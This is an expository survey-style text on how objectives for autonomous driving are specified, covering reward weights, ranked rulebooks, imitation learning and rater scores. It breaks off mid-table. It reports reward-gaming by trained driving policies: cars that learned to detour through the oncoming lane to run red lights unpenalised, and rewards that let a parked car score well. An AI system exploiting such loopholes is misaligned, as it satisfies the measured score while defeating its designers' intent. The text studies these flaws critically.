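*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025), describes training on a much larger scale. In self-play, one network controls all the road users in a simulation and learns from their combined experience. The team's simulator, Gigaflow, ran 1.6 billion km of driving in under 10 days on eight GPUs. The reward had nine terms, for goals reached, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward speed, reversing, red lights and elapsed time. Most of the weights varied randomly between simulated drivers, so some drove cautiously and others recklessly.

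The resulting software beat the previous best on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. When the team set every simulated driver to be cautious, a car covered more than 3 million km on average between incidents. The other drivers were cautious copies of the same software, and the simulation left out most of the difficulty of perception, so this result doesn't show that the software is several times better than human drivers, whose figure is 829,000 km.

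High benchmark scores are also weaker evidence of good driving than they seem, because benchmarks score the same behavior differently. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, doesn't penalize it at all. Jaeger and colleagues found a similar problem with rewards. When they rebuilt CaRL's reward to copy nuPlan's weights, CaRL's nuPlan score rose by about 2.5 points. In preliminary tests, the same reward made driving in CARLA worse, because a motionless car gets full marks for comfort, speed and distance from danger. This problem doesn't arise in nuPlan, because the car starts each clip already moving at a human driver's speed.

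### Whether the newer rewards demand safe driving

The crash checks are easy to apply to these rewards because the papers report the numbers. The table also includes the simplest reward, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road, which Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used in their self-play experiments in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

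| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Driving breaks even with parking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA, 1 km route | 49 | 0 | one crash per 10 metres |
| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan, 15-second route | 49.6 | 60 | one crash per three-quarters of a route |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, cautious setting, four goals 100 metres apart, crash at 36 km/h | −2 | 0 | one crash per 400 metres |
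| Cornelisse and colleagues, one goal | −1 | 0 | one crash per two trips |

CaRL's main reward does not even rank a parked car above one that crashes. The nuPlan version does, because it includes a bonus for each moment without a serious failure. Jaeger and colleagues added the bonus because a car that finished its route early had no reason left to avoid a collision, and the software had learned to drive aggressively. The other two rewards also rank the parked car above the crash. But all four tolerate crash rates that no one would accept on a road, and in that respect they are no better than the rewards in the earlier survey.

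Yet the Gigaflow software drove millions of simulated kilometres between incidents, even though its crash penalty was light enough that crashing every few hundred metres could still have been worthwhile. The light penalty was probably enough because, in most traffic, a skilled driver gives up very little progress by not crashing. An experiment at the University of Tartu is consistent with this. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated drivers with penalties between 0 and 1 for hitting the edge of the road. Drivers with very low penalties hit it more often, but raising the penalty above 0.25 made no difference.

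So a reward that fails the risk check can still train a safe driver. But developers can't trust it where safety and progress compete, as in thick fog, or when the right decision is not to set out. They also can't use its average score to decide whether a car is good enough to release. They can reduce the risk by not relying on the reward alone. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, reports training its planner with self-play and using a separate safety layer to check the proposed paths for collisions.

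### Why designers don't simply raise the penalty

One practical reason to keep penalties light is that a beginner crashes constantly. If each crash subtracts 829,000 points and each kilometre adds 1, the beginner soon learns to stay parked, and then it gets no practice at driving. Jaeger and colleagues keep their extra penalty small so that starting to drive early in training doesn't lower the car's score.

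Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but consider it a training problem that shouldn't determine what counts as good driving. Designers can start from software that already drives reasonably well, or they can begin training with a penalty much smaller than the true one and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The score used to judge the finished car stays fixed throughout.

CaRL already has a similar effect. Because a crash ends the drive, the car also loses the points it would have gained on the rest of the route. The effective penalty therefore grows with skill, from almost nothing for a beginner that would have crashed within 20 metres anyway to nearly 100 points for an expert that crashes early. But it can't exceed 101 points, and a car that crashes in the last 10 metres of a 1 km route loses at most 2, the same as for the detour around the van. At CaRL's rate of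 100 points per kilometre, matching the human crash figure would take a penalty of about 83 million points. Raising the penalty in stages to near that level might work, but none of these papers tried it.

### Shaping, loopholes and missing items at scale

The newer rewards still contain rules of thumb. Jaeger and colleagues say that their reward specifies what to do, not how to do it, but it also shrinks as the car moves away from the lane centre, which Knox and colleagues had classed as shaping. Without that factor, CaRL learned to drive, but without regard to lanes. Gigaflow's reward also favours the lane centre, and it encourages progress in three ways, through goals, forward speed and elapsed time, which seems to count the same thing more than once.

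Gigaflow also shows how discounting future rewards can favor running a red light. In training, a reward that arrives one step (0.3 seconds) later is worth 0.999 as much. Waiting 10 seconds at a red light therefore reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3%, and waiting two minutes reduces it by 33%. If the rest of the drive is worth 4 points, the car loses 0.13 points by waiting 10 seconds and 1.3 by waiting two minutes. The heaviest penalty for running a light is 1 point, so at the two-minute light even a driver with that penalty would score higher by going through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this problem by never keeping a simulated light red for more than 10 seconds. They report that the trained cars also wait at the longer lights in the benchmarks. This is reassuring, but the cars wait there because they had no chance in training to learn that running a long light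 scores higher.

Sisask and colleagues in Tartu tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results on a map of their own city, with a network about a tenth of the size, and found a loophole in their reward. It penalised crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane, pass the end of the line, and go through the red light without a penalty. The team examined 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this trick. Most of the others occurred because their rule and CARLA's differed on cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although the team believe that it modelled the lights in much the same way. A loophole in a reward may go unnoticed until somebody trains with that reward again under slightly different conditions.

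The Tartu reward also had no term for stopping at stop signs or yielding to pedestrians. The team tested what the cars had learned about each behavior without a reward term for it.

In 63 trials, two simulated cars approached a junction on a collision course, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of the trials the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have stopped. When the researchers hid the stop lines, the cars behaved differently in only one trial. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not to follow the right of way.

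The cars stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39% of trials. When the pedestrian was already walking across, 14% of the cars stopped before the crossing, 71% passed behind the pedestrian, and 15% drove across in front. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%, but a pedestrian might not consider it yielding if the car passes close behind.

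Adding terms is the obvious fix, but a short reward leaves out a lot. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a car trained only to reach its destination safely might drive there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Human drivers can't cope with these habits as cars trained together can. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. When Cornelisse and colleagues placed their self-play cars among replays of recorded human traffic, the cars caused collisions in 2.1% of scenarios. Training them to also stay close to human driving, using 30 minutes to three hours of examples, cut this to 0.6–0.7%, but the share of cars leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.2–1.4%. A later section covers learning the objective itself from people.

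Even the check for complete descriptions still finds a problem in Gigaflow's paper, which gives its weights in far more detail than most of the older papers did. The main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the appendix describes one only for crossing a stop line at a red light. The Tartu team noticed the conflict and could not be sure which version they were reproducing.

Sisask and colleagues propose to close the red-light loophole with an additional penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red, and to penalise cars that pass pedestrians waiting to cross. They have no such fix for stop lines. A reward for yielding needs a procedure for determining whether the car yielded in any given encounter, and they have not found a general one. Nevada's traffic law does not define "yield" either.

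## Ranking the rules a car cannot always keep

Under a weighted score, a long enough delay behind the van can justify crowding the cyclist as well as crossing the centre line. Engineers who find this unacceptable can rank the rules instead. When the car can't keep all of them, it breaks the least important ones, and by as little as possible. Researchers call this minimum-violation planning. In an early example, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), a self-driving golf cart had to get past a stalled vehicle. It pulled out, passed, and returned to its own lane, even though the road curved to the right and, without the road rules, the best path to its goal would have cut through the oncoming lane.

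### How a rulebook works

The most widely used version of this idea is the rulebook, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed for nuTonomy's robotaxis and described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a priority order. Each rule r assigns a number r(x) to a complete drive x, which includes what everyone else on the road did. The number is zero if the car kept the rule and grows as the violation gets worse.

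How violations are scored matters because the method assumes that the car will sometimes have to break a rule. Suppose a speed rule gives a score of 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above. Once the car has exceeded the limit, slowing down again doesn't lower its score. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

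The priority order is a pre-order, which means that every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and that if A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A pre-order can rank two rules level or leave them unranked relative to each other. In the examples in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable surface might rank level with respecting the lane direction, and a rulebook might not rank the safety of property against the safety of animals.

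To compare two drives, take every rule that drive x violates more than drive y does. Drive x is at least as good as y if, for each of those rules, some higher-ranked rule favours x:

whenever r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

If every rule is ranked above or below every other, the better of two drives is the one that does better on the highest rule where they differ. If some rules are not ranked against each other, some drives won't be either. Censi and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle and can stop, pass close to it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to keep its distance. Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle above both clearance and lane-keeping, but doesn't rank those two against each other. Both ways of passing therefore rank above stopping, but neither ranks above the other.

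Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because a regulator can settle the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers. But the planner has to pick one path, so each developer has to fill them. With clearance ranked first, nuTonomy's planner crossed the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle, but it stayed in the lane and passed too close when lane-keeping was ranked first.

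### Changing a rulebook

Censi and colleagues prove that developers can change a rulebook in three ways without reversing any preference it already expresses. They can rank a pair of rules that it left unranked. They can merge rules of equal rank into one, for example by taking a weighted sum of their violations. And they can add a new rule below all the others, where it only breaks ties.

A country could therefore publish a base rulebook, and a city could add its own rules at the bottom of the ranking. But if a city wants yielding to buses to outrank a national rule, it would have to insert its bus rule above that one, which can change outcomes the national rulebook had already settled.

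Merging also shows how closely ranking and weighting are related. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats both as special cases of a rulebook. A weighted score puts all the rules on one level, and a strict order puts each rule on a separate level. Many rulebooks will fall in between, with weights within each level but not across levels.

### The van under a strict order

Suppose the car must, in order of importance, avoid collisions, keep clear of the cyclist, stay on its side of the solid line, and make progress. To allow for small errors, its planner treats anything closer than 30 centimetres as a collision. It measures a line violation by how far the car extends over the line, as *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does for lane-keeping. For now, suppose the planner's forecasts are certain.

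| Option | Short of the 30 cm margin | Short of the cyclist's space | Over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 s |
| Let the cyclist go, then cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0.7 m | 10 s |
| Overtake cyclist and van together | 0 | 0.5 m | 2 m | 5 s |
| Squeeze between van and line | 15 cm | 0 | 0 | 20 s |

The first rule eliminates squeezing through, the second eliminates overtaking the cyclist, and the third eliminates crossing the line. Only waiting is left, so the planner never compares the delays. The car will therefore keep waiting even if the van has broken down and will be there until tomorrow.

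Ranking progress above the solid-line rule solves this, since passing the van takes 10 seconds and waiting takes 300. But the car will also cross the line when the van is due to leave in 11 seconds, to save one second. On an empty road, it will cut across the solid line on every bend where doing so shortens the trip even slightly.

A time limit fixes the problem with both orders. Suppose delay counts as a violation only after 60 seconds, and this delay rule ranks above the line rule, while ordinary progress stays at the bottom. If the van will leave in 11 seconds, neither option violates the delay rule, so the car follows the line rule and waits. If the van will stay for 300 seconds, waiting violates the delay rule by 240 seconds, so the car crosses the line. The count has to include the time the car has already spent waiting. Planners often look only a few seconds ahead, and one that restarted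 the count with every new plan would never reach 60.

Somebody has to choose the 60 seconds, though, and that means weighing delay against crossing the line, which the ranking was meant to avoid. A weighted score that adds 1 point per second of delay and 50 points for crossing the line would give the same choice between waiting and crossing, because crossing would score 10 + 50 = 60. The ranking does confine the weighing to those two rules, so the car still may not crowd the cyclist, however long it has waited.

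### Planners that use ranked rules

A planner has a fraction of a second to find a good path, and a strict ranking of rules is awkward to compute with. The textbook method finds the best achievable result for the top rule, holds that result fixed, then does the same for each rule down the list. Each rule adds another optimisation problem with more constraints than the last.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this by turning the order back into a single score. They gave each plan a fixed bonus for every rule it keeps, and the bonuses grow exponentially with rank. With three rules the bonuses are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, so keeping the top rule is worth more than keeping both of the others. Their planner produced 7 to 10 plans a second on a desktop computer in simulation. But the bonus depends only on whether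 the car keeps a rule. How badly it breaks one matters little except when comparing plans that keep the same rules, so reaching a centimetre over the line lowers the score almost as much as driving entirely on the wrong side.

A strict order that does measure the degree of violation has the opposite fault, because a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs a large difference on a lower one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two plans. The first violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower rule by 100, and the second violates them by 3.006 and 2. The strict order picks the first plan because it violates the higher rule by 0.001 less, even though it violates the lower rule by 98 more.

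Halder and colleagues sort violations into bands, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count the same and exceeding it by 10 would count as worse. They tried this on a car approaching a broken-down vehicle, with collisions ranked first, progress second and lane-keeping third. One plan made the most progress but never returned to its lane. Another passed the vehicle, returned to its lane and made nearly as much progress. Both fell into the same progress band, so the second plan won on lane-keeping. Bands also make the computation easier, because a planner can write the band numbers side by side as the digits of one number and look for the smallest. The winning plan scores 011, and staying behind the broken-down vehicle scores 050.

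The bands again require a choice of thresholds for every rule. They can reverse the original order, as they did here, and are meant to when the difference is trivial. But when two plans fall on either side of a band's edge, a trivial difference still determines which plan ranks higher. Halder and colleagues also think that a human operator or an automatic check should approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule, and that the car should perform a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval doesn't come.

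Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck developer owned by Daimler Truck, has tested a less strict design in simulation. The planner in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine families of rules into four tiers, for safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. The weights on violations fall from 100 million in the top tier to 1 in the bottom. Breaking a safety rule for the sake of comfort therefore carries a large penalty but isn't forbidden. Because the planner squares each violation, very small breaches of even the top rules add little penalty.

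The team ran the planner on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. It typically needed 28 milliseconds per plan, and with a time limit it never took more than 104 milliseconds. Averaged over 16 safety and traffic rules, its compliance was within 0.04 percentage points of that of the human drivers in the recordings. It did worse than the drivers on some rules, including obeying the speed limit (by 2.3 points) and staying on the drivable surface (by 2.1 points), mostly in the hardest scenes. The simulator gave the planner the exact position of everything around the car. The planner also had no equivalent for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crossings.

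### Comparing rankings with human judgement

A ranking can be consistent and still put the rules in an order that most people would reject. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested one such ranking against public opinion. The team, mostly at Motional, simulated 92 traffic scenes with several ways of driving through each. They showed 65 people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America pairs of videos of the same scene and asked which drive was more reasonable. The researchers then combined the answers into one majority-style verdict for each of 1,682 pairs.

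Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these answers. It left 118 pairs unranked and agreed with the crowd on 78.9% of the rest. The median participant agreed with the crowd's verdict 84.1% of the time. When a small learned model decided the unranked pairs, the rulebook reached 78.4%, compared with 79.1% for a model that learned one weight per rule from the data. Ranking the rules was therefore almost as accurate as weighting them, even though the ranking, unlike the weights, was not based on the crowd's answers.

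The model with learned weights and the rulebook made different kinds of mistakes. In one scene, the car had to hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The model selected hitting the pedestrian. The rulebook, which puts people first, selected hitting the vehicle, as did 29 of 34 participants. In another scene, one drive passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above clearance, so it selected the close pass. All 14 participants chose the other drive. This closely resembles the choice between squeezing past the van and crossing the line, and Helou and colleagues suggest the same fix, a threshold below which a breach of the higher rule doesn't count.

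The test covered only sunny weather on two simple maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users didn't react to the car, so it can't show where the cyclist's space should rank.

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tried a newer rulebook on the same data. Their 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ orders, far too many to examine, so they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. The resulting ranking agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs. Choosing a separate order for each scene, with safety always first, raised agreement to about 86%, and an exhaustive search found nothing better. The 86% probably overstates the agreement, since they chose the orders to fit the crowd's answers.

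A single ranking of the rules does not suit every situation. In one scene, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ranking made the car swerve to restore its distance, but most people preferred it to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had approached the car themselves. A ranking that varies with the situation can accommodate this preference, but it requires further rules for choosing which ranking applies when, and people can disagree about those too.

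### What people can read from a ranking

The strongest argument for ranking the rules is that people who will never see the software can inspect the ranking. If the car crosses the line, an engineer can point to the rule that outranked the line rule. Torc's planner records how far it relaxed each rule in every plan. Over the 150 scenes, it relaxed its rule on safe distance to other road users in 2.5% of steps and its route rule in about 17%. A planner that uses a weighted score can produce a similar log, but that log would not show whether the designers had intended the trade-off.

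A ranking can also expose a moral choice that a score would hide. In one of nuTonomy's tests, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane and both coming towards the car, which was going too fast to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Many people would object to accepting a harder crash to avoid blame, and they can do so because the priority is written down. Censi and colleagues want priorities about safety and liability to be settled by public debate and national regulation, not by engineers.

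This advantage shrinks as rulebooks grow. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in 2019, and the team estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". The reason recorded for a choice also depends on the wording of the rules. Chang and colleagues changed how they decided whether another vehicle was in front of the car or beside it. Only 23 of the rulebook's preferences changed, but in 251 cases a different rule became the deciding one, so an auditor would have seen a different reason for the same choice.

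### When every option carries some risk

So far the forecasts have been certain. On a real street, every option at the van carries some risk of a collision, and a strict order no longer works. Suppose crossing the line has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. Waiting is also risky, because someone might run into the back of the stationary car. Under the top rule, the car must cross if the risk of waiting is two in a million, but wait if it is one in two million. Nobody can measure risks that finely, yet the difference decides what the car does, and the rules about the cyclist, the line and the delay have no effect.

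Wongpiromsarn's solution is to give each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. The measure might be the average violation, the worst possible one, or the level that violations stay below in, say, 99.9% of cases. The planner then scores

violation = max(risk − threshold, 0),

so that all options below the threshold count as equally good and the lower rules can choose between them.

Ranking the rules still leaves much to the designer, as a worked example shows. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane-keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no order between them. Of the car's four options, slowing gently is the most dangerous on average, because some pedestrians will take it as an invitation to cross.

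| Option | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Square of the impact speed | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move 1 metre out of the lane | 0 | – | Lane-keeping |

Any of the four actions can be chosen without changing the rules or their order. If the designer tolerates a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going. If not, it brakes, unless the designer also tolerates leaving the lane by a metre, in which case it moves over. The car slows gently if the designer looks only at the worst case, tolerates an impact of between 175 and 225, and insists on staying in the lane, even though slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going does.

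At the van, a threshold of one in 100,000 would allow both waiting and crossing but rule out squeezing through, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a scrape. The car could then use the rules about the line and the delay to choose between waiting and crossing. But below the threshold, it would accept nine times the risk to keep a few more centimetres on its own side of the line. The threshold also applies to each decision separately. If a thousand cars each made 100 decisions a day, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of a collision, they would average one collision a day between them.

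## Learning the objective from human drivers and raters

Weights, rankings and thresholds all require a designer to put numbers on judgements that experienced drivers make without using numbers. Developers can avoid some of this work by collecting those judgements from people. They can train a network to copy recorded driving, work out which reward would explain the recordings, or ask people which of several drives is best.

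### Copying recorded driving

In imitation learning, a developer cuts recordings of human driving into short examples, each pairing the car's sensor data with the path the driver then took. A neural network outputs a path for each example, and training adjusts the network to bring its path closer to the driver's. Nobody has to decide how much delay justifies crossing the lane line to pass a double-parked van, because the recordings should show what drivers do.

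Waymo found early on that copying expert drivers wasn't enough. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving. A separate perception system gave it a top-down view of each scene, so it only had to learn to plan. The researchers then simulated a two-way street with a car parked at the side, and ran it 20 times with different starting positions and speeds. The network hit the parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In another 20 runs, they started the car off-centre and at an angle before a bend, and it never recovered.

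One reason is that the network learns from situations human drivers got into but has to handle the ones its own driving creates. *RoaD* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes how errors then compound. A network that makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 averages 0.2 bad steps in a 20-second drive of 200 steps if it recovers at once. If a mistake puts it somewhere no recorded driver has been, and it never recovers, the average is about 19. Developers can collect examples of recovery by recording what a human does after taking over from the software. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), a paper on learning from such takeovers, traces this method to an earlier system called HG-DAgger.

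A network that imitates human drivers can also learn the wrong cue. Recorded cars are already slowing down as they near a stop sign, so a network that receives the car's past motion may learn to stop only if the car is already slowing. Such a network never begins to slow when it drives by itself. Researchers call this the copycat problem and still try to avoid it. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an openly published training recipe, withholds the car's speed from the network until the network has learned to interpret the camera images.

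Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of their examples. They also shifted the recorded car by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a path back to where the driver had gone. Some of these artificial paths hit other vehicles or left the road, so they added penalties for both. For a random half of the examples, they dropped the copying objective and kept only the penalties and some auxiliary prediction tasks. The network recovered from every off-centre start and hit the parked car in 10% of runs, some of which may have started too fast for any driver to avoid it. The network also drove a real car, although they judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

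The penalties are an objective that the designers had to write by hand, because good drivers almost never crash and so their recordings contain hardly any examples of what to avoid.

Choosing which recordings to train on also specifies behaviour. Bansal and colleagues removed stretches in which the car stood still for a long time. Little happens in these stretches, but removing them leaves few examples of how long a good driver waits behind a van. NVIDIA trained the model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, where customs differ. Before labelling clips by hand, annotators removed those that showed illegal or unsafe driving, so someone had to decide whether to keep a clip of a driver briefly crossing a solid line to give a cyclist room.

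### When the path closer to the human's is worse

Engineers often measure how closely a network copies a human driver by average displacement error, the average distance between the network's path and the driver's recorded path at matching moments. This can be misleading because there is often more than one good path.

Suppose a mattress lies in the middle of a wide lane, and a car can pass equally well 1.5 metres to the left or right of its centre. The recorded driver went left. A car that goes right is 3 metres from the driver's path as it passes, while a car that drives straight over the middle of the mattress is only 1.5 metres away and so has the smaller error.

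Training can produce the same mistake. If half of the recorded drivers pass on each side and training minimises the squared distance, always passing on the left has an average error of (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. Driving over the mattress has an error of 2.25, so the network learns to drive over it. KE:SAI describes this problem at forks in the road, where the average of two correct paths runs between the lanes. Its model, like NVIDIA's, uses a decoder that starts from random noise and refines it into a path, so it can learn both options and choose one. This helps with training, but a test that compares the chosen path with a single recording can still penalise a good choice.

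The measure was also misleading in practice. On 10,000 recorded examples, the network that Bansal and colleagues trained only to copy human drivers had smaller errors than their full network, although the full network drove far better.

### Inferring the reward behind the driving

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same recordings but looks for the reward that would explain them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, describe the aim as extracting what human drivers try to optimise. In the simplest version, the reward R(x) of a path x is a weighted sum, as in a hand-written score. The maximum-entropy method assumes that drivers usually, but not always, choose paths with high rewards:

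P(x) = e^R(x) / (sum of e^R(y) over all available paths y).

A computer then searches for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable.

In the van example, suppose the penalty is a points for each second of delay and b points for crossing the line. If waiting takes d seconds longer than crossing, the odds that a driver crosses are e^(ad − b) to 1. Suppose half of the recorded drivers cross when waiting would take 20 seconds longer, and 90% cross when it would take 40 seconds longer. The even split gives b = 20a. The 90% gives odds of 9 to 1, so e^(20a) = 9, a ≈ 0.11 and b ≈ 2.2. Crossing the line therefore carries the same penalty as 20 seconds of delay, and this figure comes from the drivers' choices, so no designer had to choose it.

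The designer still chooses which items go into the sum. If many of these drivers waited because a cyclist was beside them, and the sum leaves out cyclists, the result will look as if drivers dislike crossing lines. The collision penalty is harder to learn, because if no recorded driver hits anything, a huge penalty explains the recordings about as well as one ten times larger. The data therefore can't show how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk.

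Planners that use this method have therefore kept safety separate from the learned objective. *Driving with Style* (2019) reports that weights learned from human drives worked better than weights tuned by experts, but the planner also had to satisfy constraints that the learned reward could not override. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner at Motional that generates many paths, discards some with a simple safety filter, and scores the rest with a model trained on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. The car then drove itself on the Strip, through heavy traffic and hotel drop-off zones.

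### Asking people which drive is better

Copying and inverse reinforcement learning both treat the recorded driver as a good model. Raters can also prefer a path that nobody drove. A developer generates several paths for the same scene, shows them to people in pairs, and fits a score s to their choices, commonly with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If three out of four raters prefer crossing the line to waiting, crossing scores ln 3 ≈ 1.1 points more. The developer then trains the planner to produce higher-scoring paths. Many newer methods skip the score and train the network directly on the preference pairs, as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains.

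Two paths get the same score when raters split evenly between them. This can happen because all the raters are indifferent, or because half of them cycle to work and insist on waiting while the other half drive and insist on crossing. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, but in the second, the result depends on which raters were chosen. *Drive My Way* (2026) avoids averaging by learning a profile of each user's driving habits and adjusting the car to it. This could make passengers more comfortable, but the car has no such profile for the cyclists outside.

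The preferences often come from people only indirectly. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, picks the better path in each pair. Training on its choices raised a score based on human ratings by 4.07% over a model tuned only by imitation. DriveDPO builds its pairs from similarity to human driving and simulated safety scores, so its preferences still depend partly on a hand-written formula.

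### Waymo's rater feedback score

Waymo's public dataset for end-to-end driving shows that the instructions to raters can contain much of a specification. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded 20-second scenes, chosen for rare events such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over. A rater finds the moment when the event becomes visible and selects three five-second paths, at least one of them good, from a set of candidates generated by a prediction model. The set usually has fewer than 12 paths.

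Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more when a path has several faults. Without an extra deduction, a near miss loses 2 points, the same as needless braking and hesitation together. A path that is both unsafe and illegal could still score 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. They give no figure for how often raters agree.

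The rater feedback score compares a model's path with the three rated ones. For each rated path, it calculates

rating × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0),

where m is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise distances between the two paths, each divided by its tolerance. A model that stays within both tolerances gets the full rating. The best of the three results counts, averaged over two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead, and anything below 4 becomes 4. At 40 km/h and above, the tolerances at 3 seconds are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. They shrink to half of that at walking pace.

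This is fairer than displacement error, because raters can give both ways around the mattress a 10. But it is too coarse to separate the two ways past the van. Crossing the line leaves a metre beside the van and squeezing through leaves 15 centimetres, so the paths are 85 centimetres apart. At 30 km/h, the sideways tolerance at 3 seconds is 86 centimetres, so if a rater gives crossing a 10, a model that squeezes through at the same speed also scores 10, even if the rater gave squeezing a 2. Because of the floor of 4, a model that turns right where every rated path turns left also gets the same score as one that follows a path rated 3.

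Among 19 models submitted to Waymo's leaderboard, smaller displacement errors were only weakly correlated with higher rater scores. Poutine, a model trained to raise the rater score, scored 7.986, while AutoVLA, trained to reduce displacement error, scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the reward, although the two models were also trained on different data.

Training on ratings can improve a network only if some of the paths it proposes are better than its usual driving. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained by copying tended to propose variations on one manoeuvre, and even the best of 128 samples scored below the recorded drive's 8.13. The researchers made their network propose paths for eight different intentions, then trained it on the rater score, which rose from 7.681 to 8.211 on held-out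 scenes. That is slightly above the recorded drives' score, but it doesn't show that the model drives better than people. Waymo's recordings mix human and autonomous driving, the model never controlled a car in the test, and a path that leaves a metre of clearance can get the same score as one that leaves 15 centimetres.

### Finding the rare situations

However developers learn the objective, the data must include rare situations. An automated search of one set of Waymo logs, covering 6.4 million miles, selected 6,888 miles using written criteria for cyclists, roadworks, debris and other categories. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the results, or 0.03% of the total miles.

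*nuReasoning* (2026) instead has a model grade each scene's difficulty out of 10. Experts checked the scenes graded 5 or higher and accepted 81.72% of them. No expert looked at the scenes graded below 5, so it isn't known how many of those were important. Only about 80 of the final 20,000 clips (0.4%) have a grade of 9 or 10.

### How current end-to-end models combine these methods

The NVIDIA model in *Alpamayo-R1* first learned to copy driving. It then learned from 700,000 clips with written explanations, such as slowing down because of a stop sign, so that it would produce an explanation along with each path. Finally, NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning, adding three rewards one at a time. Another AI model graded the explanation from 0 to 5, a rule-based check gave 1 point if the explanation matched the path and 0 if it didn't, and a formula penalised collisions, jerky motion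 and distance from the recorded path.

| Training | Distance from recorded path | Explanation grade | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
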